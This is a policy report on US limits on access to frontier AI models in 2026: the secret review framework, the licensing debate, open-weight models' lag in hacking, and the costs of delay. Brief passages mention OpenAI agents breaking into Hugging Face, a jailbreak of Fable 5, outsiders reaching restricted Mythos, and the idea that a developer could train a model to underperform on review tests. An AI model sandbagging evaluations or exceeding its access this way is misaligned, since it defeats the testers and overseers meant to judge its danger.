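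OpenAI complied with the government's request but objected to it. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post, and the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It also said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and had not crossed the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged some uncertainty about what people could do with the model combined with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. Still, Altman's post shows that the government's request changed the plan.

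The accounts differ on who chose the 20 customers. The Associated Press described them as approved by the Trump administration. In an announcement quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI did not say whether officials could have rejected any of them.

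### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

Section 2 of the order required a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Without coordination, several companies might scan the same program and send its maintainers the same report. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, check that the flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute them. Companies join voluntarily.

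In the week of the launch, one source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. Two people familiar with the matter said Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, their programmes for defenders. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* sets out both accounts and sides with CNBC's sources.

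The official's reply doesn't fully contradict the report, because officials could approve the list of partners who get a model first without deciding whether the public may have it. The order calls for developers and the government to choose partners together, so a developer that takes part has already agreed to give officials some say. The important question is who prevails when they disagree about a partner, and neither CNBC's sources nor the White House gave an example of such a disagreement.

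Lutnick exempted selected American organisations from his export order on Mythos 5, which is the clearest evidence that officials have controlled a list of who gets access. He could choose them only because the order was in force. There is no publicly known case of officials removing a partner from a developer's list since he lifted the order.

De Mooy (2026) noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government had published no criteria for becoming a partner, and put the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100 in early August. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership in September as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

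### What is known about the secret framework

The White House went over its new framework with companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies in the process would get the details. Nearly everything the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed by officials.

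According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The order, by contrast, covers models based on their hacking ability alone. Officials may have widened the category to include other dangers, such as biological weapons, or Axios' sources may have simplified the framework when describing it.

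The framework excludes open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios's sources said it explicitly avoids restricting such models once developers have released them. The exemption reduces the burden on companies trying to catch up with the leaders, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that open-weight developers did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some worried that customers would prefer closed models that could be presented as "government-approved".

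During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Employees' access would be limited, and Nolan takes "employees" to include the developer's own staff. Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working with an unreleased model. Limiting staff access would reduce that kind of risk, but it could also slow repairs, since engineers need to use a model to fix faults that the reviewers find.

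Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. This lets officials test something close to what customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, with no single office in charge.

### What the government has disclosed since

In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, asked four agencies for the text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It also asked who the partners were and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued the agencies on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

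The first release, in mid-September, contained 132 pages from the White House science office, but officials had blacked out almost everything (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but on 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

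The office had to provide an index of the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged government communications such as internal deliberations. The third exemption is hard to apply to finished rules that officials have already discussed with outside companies. The other two may still be enough to keep the document secret, and a judge would have to examine each.

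The White House has been more open about a separate agreement with developers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six companies signed a one-page safety accord on 29 September, which President Trump called "morally binding". The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehave (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

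In early December the six companies each agreed to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

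None of these published commitments covers who gets a new model first. As of early December 2026, the government has not published the framework, the list of trusted partners or the criteria for choosing them.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the administration has created a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice without a law behind it. It points out that the order disclaimed any licensing on 2 June, Commerce cut off Anthropic's models on 12 June, and OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks later. In the think tank's view, the action against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement was voluntary only in name.

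People on the right make the same charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, called the testing programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what Biden had produced.

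The administration replies that companies take part voluntarily, and some evidence supports this. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models before Trump signed the order, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, Forlini reported. Developers have their own reasons to cooperate, since government testers may find dangerous behaviour they have missed, and they can reassure customers by saying that a model has been through a federal review.

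An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have created compulsory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. This is a good argument against a formal licence, but it is much less reassuring about informal pressure, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. The Commerce Department could also turn to export controls, which courts have little power to review.

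The two sides mostly agree about what happened in June and July but disagree about what would have happened if a company had refused. The table lists the facts that would help settle this.

| Situation | If the review is voluntary | If it works as a licence | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses the review and releases a covered model | Officials accept the decision | Officials block the model or punish the company | No known case |
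| The 30 days end without an answer | The developer goes ahead | The developer waits for clearance | The framework is secret; OpenAI waited for clearance in July, before it existed |
| The developer wants a partner that officials oppose | The developer decides | Officials decide | CNBC's sources say lists need approval; the White House says it does not approve releases |
| Officials ask a developer to delay | They mention no penalty | They hint at export controls or lost contracts | The talks are private |

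The closest case to a refusal came on 12 June, when Anthropic decided not to withdraw Fable 5 and received an export order within hours. This supports the critics, because two weeks later OpenAI's managers could hardly have ignored what had happened to Anthropic. But Anthropic had not refused a review. Government testers had reportedly examined Fable before its release, and the dispute was about a jailbreak discovered afterwards. The case shows that officials were willing to force a model off the market, but not that they would punish a developer for skipping the review.

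"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to release a finished product, held it back because officials asked, and released it after they agreed. Critics have much less evidence that the August framework works the same way. If a developer released a covered model without review and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence against their claim.

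A formal licence might even be easier for companies than informal approval, because they would know what to submit, what standard to meet and where to appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation's complaint that nobody knows the requirements applies particularly to informal approval, since officials can change their demands from one model to the next without changing any rule.

### Who loses from the secrecy?

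In September, 28 organisations, including the Center for American Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could strengthen the leaders' hold on the market. Stan (2026) made a similar case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

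The review also has drawbacks for the large companies, because their models are the ones likely to face it and a month's wait sets them back when rivals are releasing models of their own. A small developer whose model falls well below the threshold has nothing to submit. The disadvantage is more serious for a company about to reach the frontier, because it has to decide how to train, secure and launch its model without knowing the rules, while its larger competitors have discussed them with the officials who will apply them.

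Customers also struggle to plan. In a declaration supporting Protect Democracy's case, a representative of Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June order, said it had to make business decisions without knowing whether the government could suspend a model "under criteria I cannot read" (Protect Democracy, 2026). Publishing the criteria would help such a company judge which models were at risk, though it would not prevent every sudden suspension.

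Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The bank in Ohio would be at a disadvantage if a larger competitor got several extra weeks to scan its software for flaws. The Center for American Progress imagines a worse case, in which the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The Center offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders can't rule it out because they don't know who is on the list or why.

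Allied governments don't know whether they will get early access. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. The answer matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June release. If American developers had to stop giving the institute early access, the American government would lose a useful second opinion.

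Congress also needs the information. According to the complaint in Protect Democracy (2026), the government says Gold Eagle depends on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. Members were therefore debating whether to support a programme whose terms of participation the public could not read.

### The case for classifying the tests

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A useful test of hacking may include attack methods that only the NSA knows, or flaws that nobody has repaired. Publishing those would help the hackers the policy is meant to stop. Developers could also train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score would then no longer measure its real ability. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could train its model to do badly on those questions.

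The 28 organisations accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of the framework for security or confidentiality. The White House has defended keeping some aspects of the evaluation secret, TechRadar reported. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether to publish rules that would be of little use to a hacker, such as how long a review can last, who can become a partner and how a developer can appeal.

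De Mooy suggests that the government publish the kinds of AI capability that trigger a review, following the example of export controls. For decades it has published technical thresholds for those controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies can use the thresholds to work out whether they need a licence.

The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can count the bits in an encryption key, but no simple number measures how well a model can hack. A published list of worrying abilities would give developers a warning, but not the exact threshold. The order partly solves this problem by letting developers ask the government about a model that is still in development, provided that officials answer promptly and will talk to small companies as well as large ones.

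De Mooy's other proposals would reveal even less about the tests. She wants a fixed time limit for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would have to give written reasons for any restriction, and the developer could appeal to another government authority. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These rules would answer much of the criticism that the reviews amount to licensing, because a developer could release its model if officials did nothing.

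The public has less independent information about the tests than it might have had. De Mooy cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If officials keep both the rules and the results secret, voters and Congress cannot tell whether the reviews catch anything dangerous.

### When developers hold models back themselves

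Developers were limiting early access before the government asked them to, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

The pause goes further than anything developers are asked to do under the order. The order's 30-day period has a fixed end, but Anthropic's pause depends on a technical improvement that the company itself has to judge. Customers who want the new models could find the pause as frustrating as a government order, and they have no more right to appeal it. But they can buy from a competitor, which they could not do if the government held back every comparable model.

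Anthropic has a financial reason to end the pause, because it earns nothing from customers who can't use its new models. It also has a reason to continue the pause, because a serious attack using one of those models would damage the company and might bring another federal order. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight it gives to each reason, or whether fear of the government influenced the decision.

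The pause also makes the choice of trusted partners more important. It applies to general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to selected organisations, which might then have it to themselves for months instead of the two weeks OpenAI's partners had with GPT-5.6. A company left off the list would lose much more than it did in July, whether Anthropic or the government chose the partners.

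## Do access limits keep capabilities from the people they target?

Access limits keep a capability from most of the people they target for some months, but not permanently. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to keep every foreigner from using Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic already offered only to chosen partners. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model for anyone to download. Britain's AI Security Institute found that this model broke into the institute's newest simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 8 December 2026).

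A delay of about five months can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix their software and the limit keeps out dangerous users.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They find the most recent closed model that an open-weight model matches, then count the time between the two releases. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so the gap is also a rough measure of how far China is behind the United States.

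Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combined many benchmarks into one index of general ability. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. The test was lenient, because Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months.

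Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how the tests are run, since private testers often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse.

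CAISI avoided that problem by downloading the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and running them on its own servers. It used item response theory, a method also used to mark exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview varied widely by test. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent against Mythos Preview's 99.5 on a public set of school mathematics problems, but 41.7 against 80.1 on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

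AISI tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on the simulated networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. The table also includes estimates from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch's index of hacking ability.

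| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best available each day | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
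| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months, from the release of Mythos 5 to that of Kimi's weights |

### Is the gap the same for hacking?

In these figures, the gap isn't consistently larger or smaller for hacking than for general ability. CAISI found a smaller gap for hacking, while Epoch found a larger one. But Epoch's two estimates cover different periods, and its stricter test of general ability gave a gap of six months, almost the same as its figure for hacking.

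The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models is also less steady, because closed models have improved in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so its release in April left open models much further behind. In July, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that the narrower gap did not show how quickly open models would match Mythos Preview.

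An individual model can also be much closer to the frontier in ordinary work than in hacking, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 was.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. American policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. In a broader ranking of written answers, it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less.

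Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the release of Kimi K3 had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot acknowledged that the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to do well on benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its wider ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

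A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, they gave the model known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and scored how far it got towards a working attack. In another, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Most of the results below come from this assessment, but the American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

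| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 per cent | 76.2 per cent on average |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended with the ability to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was therefore far behind in hacking, although it did better than GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 could solve some long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025, but was less reliable than the best closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That is plausible because American safeguards make hacking skills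 harder to copy, but nobody has shown that it happened here.

The results exaggerate the difference a criminal would notice between the American models and Kimi K3. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but a criminal with an ordinary Fable account would find many requests blocked. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so it might be more useful to that criminal even though it is the weaker model.

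Officials drew different lessons from Kimi K3. David Sacks, who had earlier been the administration's AI czar, found the model's success "concerning" and warned, "This is how you lose the AI race", according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. He blamed rules that slow American companies. The joint test supports a narrower worry, because the restricted American models were still well ahead in the ability the limits were meant to contain.

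The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was more concerned about dependence on Chinese models. Its November report found that Chinese open-weight models were already common across the American economy, mainly because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as American ones, and that much of this use was hard to track. The committee chairmen compared them to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and Congress later paid billions to remove. Limits on access to American models do not reduce this dependence and may increase it by giving customers another reason to use Chinese ones.

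In late June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to reserve such abilities for well-meaning users. Kimi K3's results showed that this claim was premature, but by December it was true of Mythos 5's abilities, at least on AISI's tests. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one of the new networks in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they suggest that the two are close. Kimi K3.1 Pro never refused, and each successful attack with it cost about $42.

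None of these networks had people defending it, so the tests don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. Neither model completed the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed. The closed models are still ahead, and AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held".

### What follows from exempting open models

The White House's August framework applies only to closed models. If officials spend a month reviewing one, an equally capable open model may still be released on schedule. The government's 30 days come before partners get access, so a long review can also shorten the defenders' head start. It shortens it by less if the open model's developer is waiting to distil the closed model, because delaying the American release then delays the open model too.

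Extending the review to open models would not solve the problem, since the order's procedure is voluntary and the leading open developers are in China. It would apply mainly to American companies that publish weights. That is a reasonable argument for the exemption, but reviewing an open model can still be useful, because it gives the developer a chance to fix a problem or warn defenders before the weights are public.

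Z.ai did roughly this voluntarily in August. It delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that selected security partners had access in the meantime. The framework would not require even that of an American company publishing a similar model.

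Open models also help defenders, including those that American developers leave off their access lists. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One critic quoted there replied that hospitals can't change their tactics as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can do so in a week.

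### What is a six-month head start worth?

A simple calculation shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose defenders get a new model at month 0 and it immediately finds 1,000 serious flaws. Each month, defenders repair a fixed share of the flaws that remain. At month 6, an equally good open-weight model is released, which criminals can use to find the same flaws. These figures are assumptions, not estimates.

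If a share *r* of the remaining flaws is repaired each month, the number left after *t* months is 1,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 10 per cent a month, 900 are left after one month, 810 after two and 531 after six. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical bank whose systems contain five of the flaws, assuming that each repair is independent of the others.

| Assumed share repaired each month | Flaws left at month 6 | Flaws left at month 9 | Chance that the bank has repaired all five by month 6 |
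|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 886 | 834 | Almost zero |
| 10 per cent | 531 | 387 | 2 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 118 | 40 | 53 per cent |

At the slowest speed, defenders waste most of the head start. At the fastest, they remove almost 90% of the flaws, but the bank still has a nearly 50% chance of being exposed.

Keeping the model restricted for three more months helps medium-speed defenders most, letting them repair 144 more flaws. Slow defenders repair only 52 more, and fast defenders repair 78 more because they have few left.

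Faster repair can replace a longer restriction. If 10 per cent of the remaining flaws are repaired each month, extending the head start from six months to a year leaves 282 of 1,000 flaws. Repairing 20 per cent a month leaves 262 after only six months. Paying for more repairs therefore removes slightly more flaws than another six months of restricted access would, and nobody has to wait longer for the model.

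The open-source projects that receive Anthropic's reports have been about as slow as the first row shows, while Mozilla repaired Firefox quickly, at a speed much closer to that in the last row.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that each fix protects everyone at once. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers there used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The calculation also assumes, pessimistically, that criminals find every flaw on the day the open model appears, when in practice they would need time and money to search.

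### Can a provider tell who a user is?

A six-month head start lasts the full six months only if the people targeted by the limits cannot use the closed model. A provider can cheaply and instantly estimate a user's location from their IP address and the country of their payment card. This is often good enough for ordinary customers, but people can disguise their connection or pay through somebody else.

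Nationality is much harder to establish because nothing in the connection reveals it. A French engineer working in Texas on a visa may have an American address, bank card and driving licence. Her colleague with a French passport may have a green card, which exempts its holder from the limits. Checking driving licences would wrongly admit the engineer, and checking passports alone would wrongly exclude her colleague, as well as the many American citizens who have no passport. The provider would need immigration papers from some users and would have to check again when their status changed.

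Developers have published little about the cost or accuracy of their identity checks, so this example also uses assumed figures. Suppose a provider checks 100 million users at $1 each, and 10,000 of them are dangerous. The checks cost $100 million. If they catch 95 per cent of the dangerous users, 500 get through. If they also wrongly reject 1 per cent of the other users, about a million people lose access, or roughly 105 for every dangerous user stopped.

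Checking a few hundred organisations is far more practical than checking every user of a public model, because staff can examine each application and telephone the applicant. This is one reason limits on a model like Mythos 5 hold better than a nationality rule for a public one. These limits can still fail, as they did in April when outsiders reached a restricted version of Mythos.

Even a perfect identity check covers only the person who opens the account. In a company, hundreds of employees may use the model through one shared connection, and some may not know which model they are using. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for software that automatically switches to the newest model, or falls back on a restricted one when its usual model is unavailable. It also warned that a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the client intervened.

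A reseller deliberately hides its customers by sending their requests through its own accounts, so the developer sees one customer where there may be thousands. The developer can look for unusual volumes and close an account, which cuts off everyone using it until the reseller opens another. These interruptions are a serious nuisance to a company that wants millions of answers for distillation, but they matter much less to a hacker who needs a few dozen.

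### Whom do the limits stop?

A rule that restricts access by nationality works best on people who obey it, including those who pose no threat. For example, a German hospital and a Canadian engineer at a bank would both stop using the model the day the rule took effect.

Limits on use probably stop many casual offenders, who have a chatbot account but don't know how to run a model themselves. Someone who only wants to try a little hacking may give up when a classifier blocks the request. A home computer also has far too little memory for a model like Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each.

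Organised criminals can rent the machines needed to run open-weight models. Within nine days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, but a gang that hacks hospitals will ignore the licence terms. Limits on closed models therefore mainly leave such groups with older tools. A rule based on nationality would not restrict American criminals' access to closed models.

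Chinese intelligence services can use American models under false identities or run a Chinese model on their own machines. They can't easily get a closed model that is available only to vetted partners and is better than any open one. Closed models still had that lead in December 2026, when OpenAI's newest models could complete a network attack that Kimi K3.1 Pro could not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

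## What does delay cost, and who bears it?

In the summer of 2026, federal access limits kept two American developers' newest models from the public for less than three weeks each, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of what that cost. Most of the argument is about the effects of longer or repeated delays. If the government is too slow to let people release and use AI, American companies can lose ground to China and defenders have to wait for good tools. Delay in acting against a dangerous model could also let criminals or hostile states do irreversible damage.

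### The signing that Trump cancelled

Fear of losing ground to China nearly stopped Executive Order 14409. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May 2026 in front of technology executives. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

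David Sacks, who had already left his post as the administration's AI czar, reportedly called the president that morning without telling other officials, one of whom said he "derailed it". Sacks is said to have told Trump that the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading. The industry was divided, however. OpenAI supported the order, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

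Trump signed a revised version of the order in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared it with the May draft and found two notable differences. The government could have a model for up to 30 days before other partners, instead of up to 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The Commerce Secretary was also added to the officials whom the NSA consults. The clause disclaiming any licensing requirement was already in the May draft. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but "lost the war", because the final order was so similar to the draft.

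### Would a month's delay lose the race?

Sacks argues that America's lead is too short to allow for regulatory delays. In June he put it at "six to nine months" and added that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) also quotes his warning that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". He wanted developers to be free to release models without permission, with targeted measures for particular risks.

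By Sacks's own estimate, a 30-day delay would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the American lead. If the lead is four months, as Epoch AI's average for general ability suggests, the delay would use up a quarter. That loss is real, but it doesn't grow with each model. If a developer plans to release models in January, April and July, and each waits a month for review, they come out in February, May and August. Each is only one month late because the developer's engineers can build the next model while officials test the last.

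This assumes that the review doesn't slow the developer's own work. The White House's August framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the review. Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If the company's engineers had to use an older model for a month, they might build the next one more slowly, and the delays would accumulate with each review. Sacks's argument is strongest here, but officials could address much of it by letting staff keep using the model under close monitoring.

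Kimi K3 is weaker evidence for his case than he suggests. It came out six weeks after Trump signed the order, before the White House had finished the review framework. By then, federal action had held back Anthropic's two models for eighteen days and GPT-5.6 for about two weeks. Those delays are too short to explain how the Chinese company Moonshot had come so close to the American leaders. But the model's success makes a long delay more dangerous, because it shows that the American lead is short. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China's lag as having shrunk from up to five years to just a few months.

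Sacks also defended the June order against Anthropic, which was much more disruptive than a 30-day review. The order was not very targeted, since it barred every foreign national, though he could argue that it dealt with a specific danger while a review applies to every capable model.

### What if reviews pile up?

The delay grows if models arrive faster than officials can test them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein cite him when they question whether CAISI has enough staff to do the testing.

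On average, the number of models under review at one time is the number arriving each month multiplied by the length of each review in months. If two models arrive each month, the 90-day reviews in the May draft would have kept six in testing at once, and 30-day reviews would keep two. Shortening the window therefore cut both the wait and the staff and computers needed by two thirds, a bigger change than Cooksey's verdict implies.

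The table shows what would happen in a hypothetical case where developers submitted a model every 15 days and each review took the full 30 days.

| Model | Day of submission | Delay if officials can review one model at a time | Delay if they can review two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 15 | 45 days | 30 days |
| 6th | 75 | 105 days | 30 days |
| 12th | 165 | 195 days | 30 days |

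If only one model could be reviewed at a time, the twelfth model would come out more than six months late, which is as long as the lead at the low end of Sacks's estimate. A second team of reviewers would eliminate the queue.

Not every new model would cross the NSA's threshold. On paper, a developer could also refuse to wait beyond 30 days, since the review is voluntary. But the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the 30 days begin when a developer submits its model or when testing starts.

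### Customers and Anthropic

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for eighteen days in June. The disruption was smaller than it might have been, because the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept running, so most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued the government, said it had already built its platform on Fable. A firm in that position would have had to test its software again with another model.

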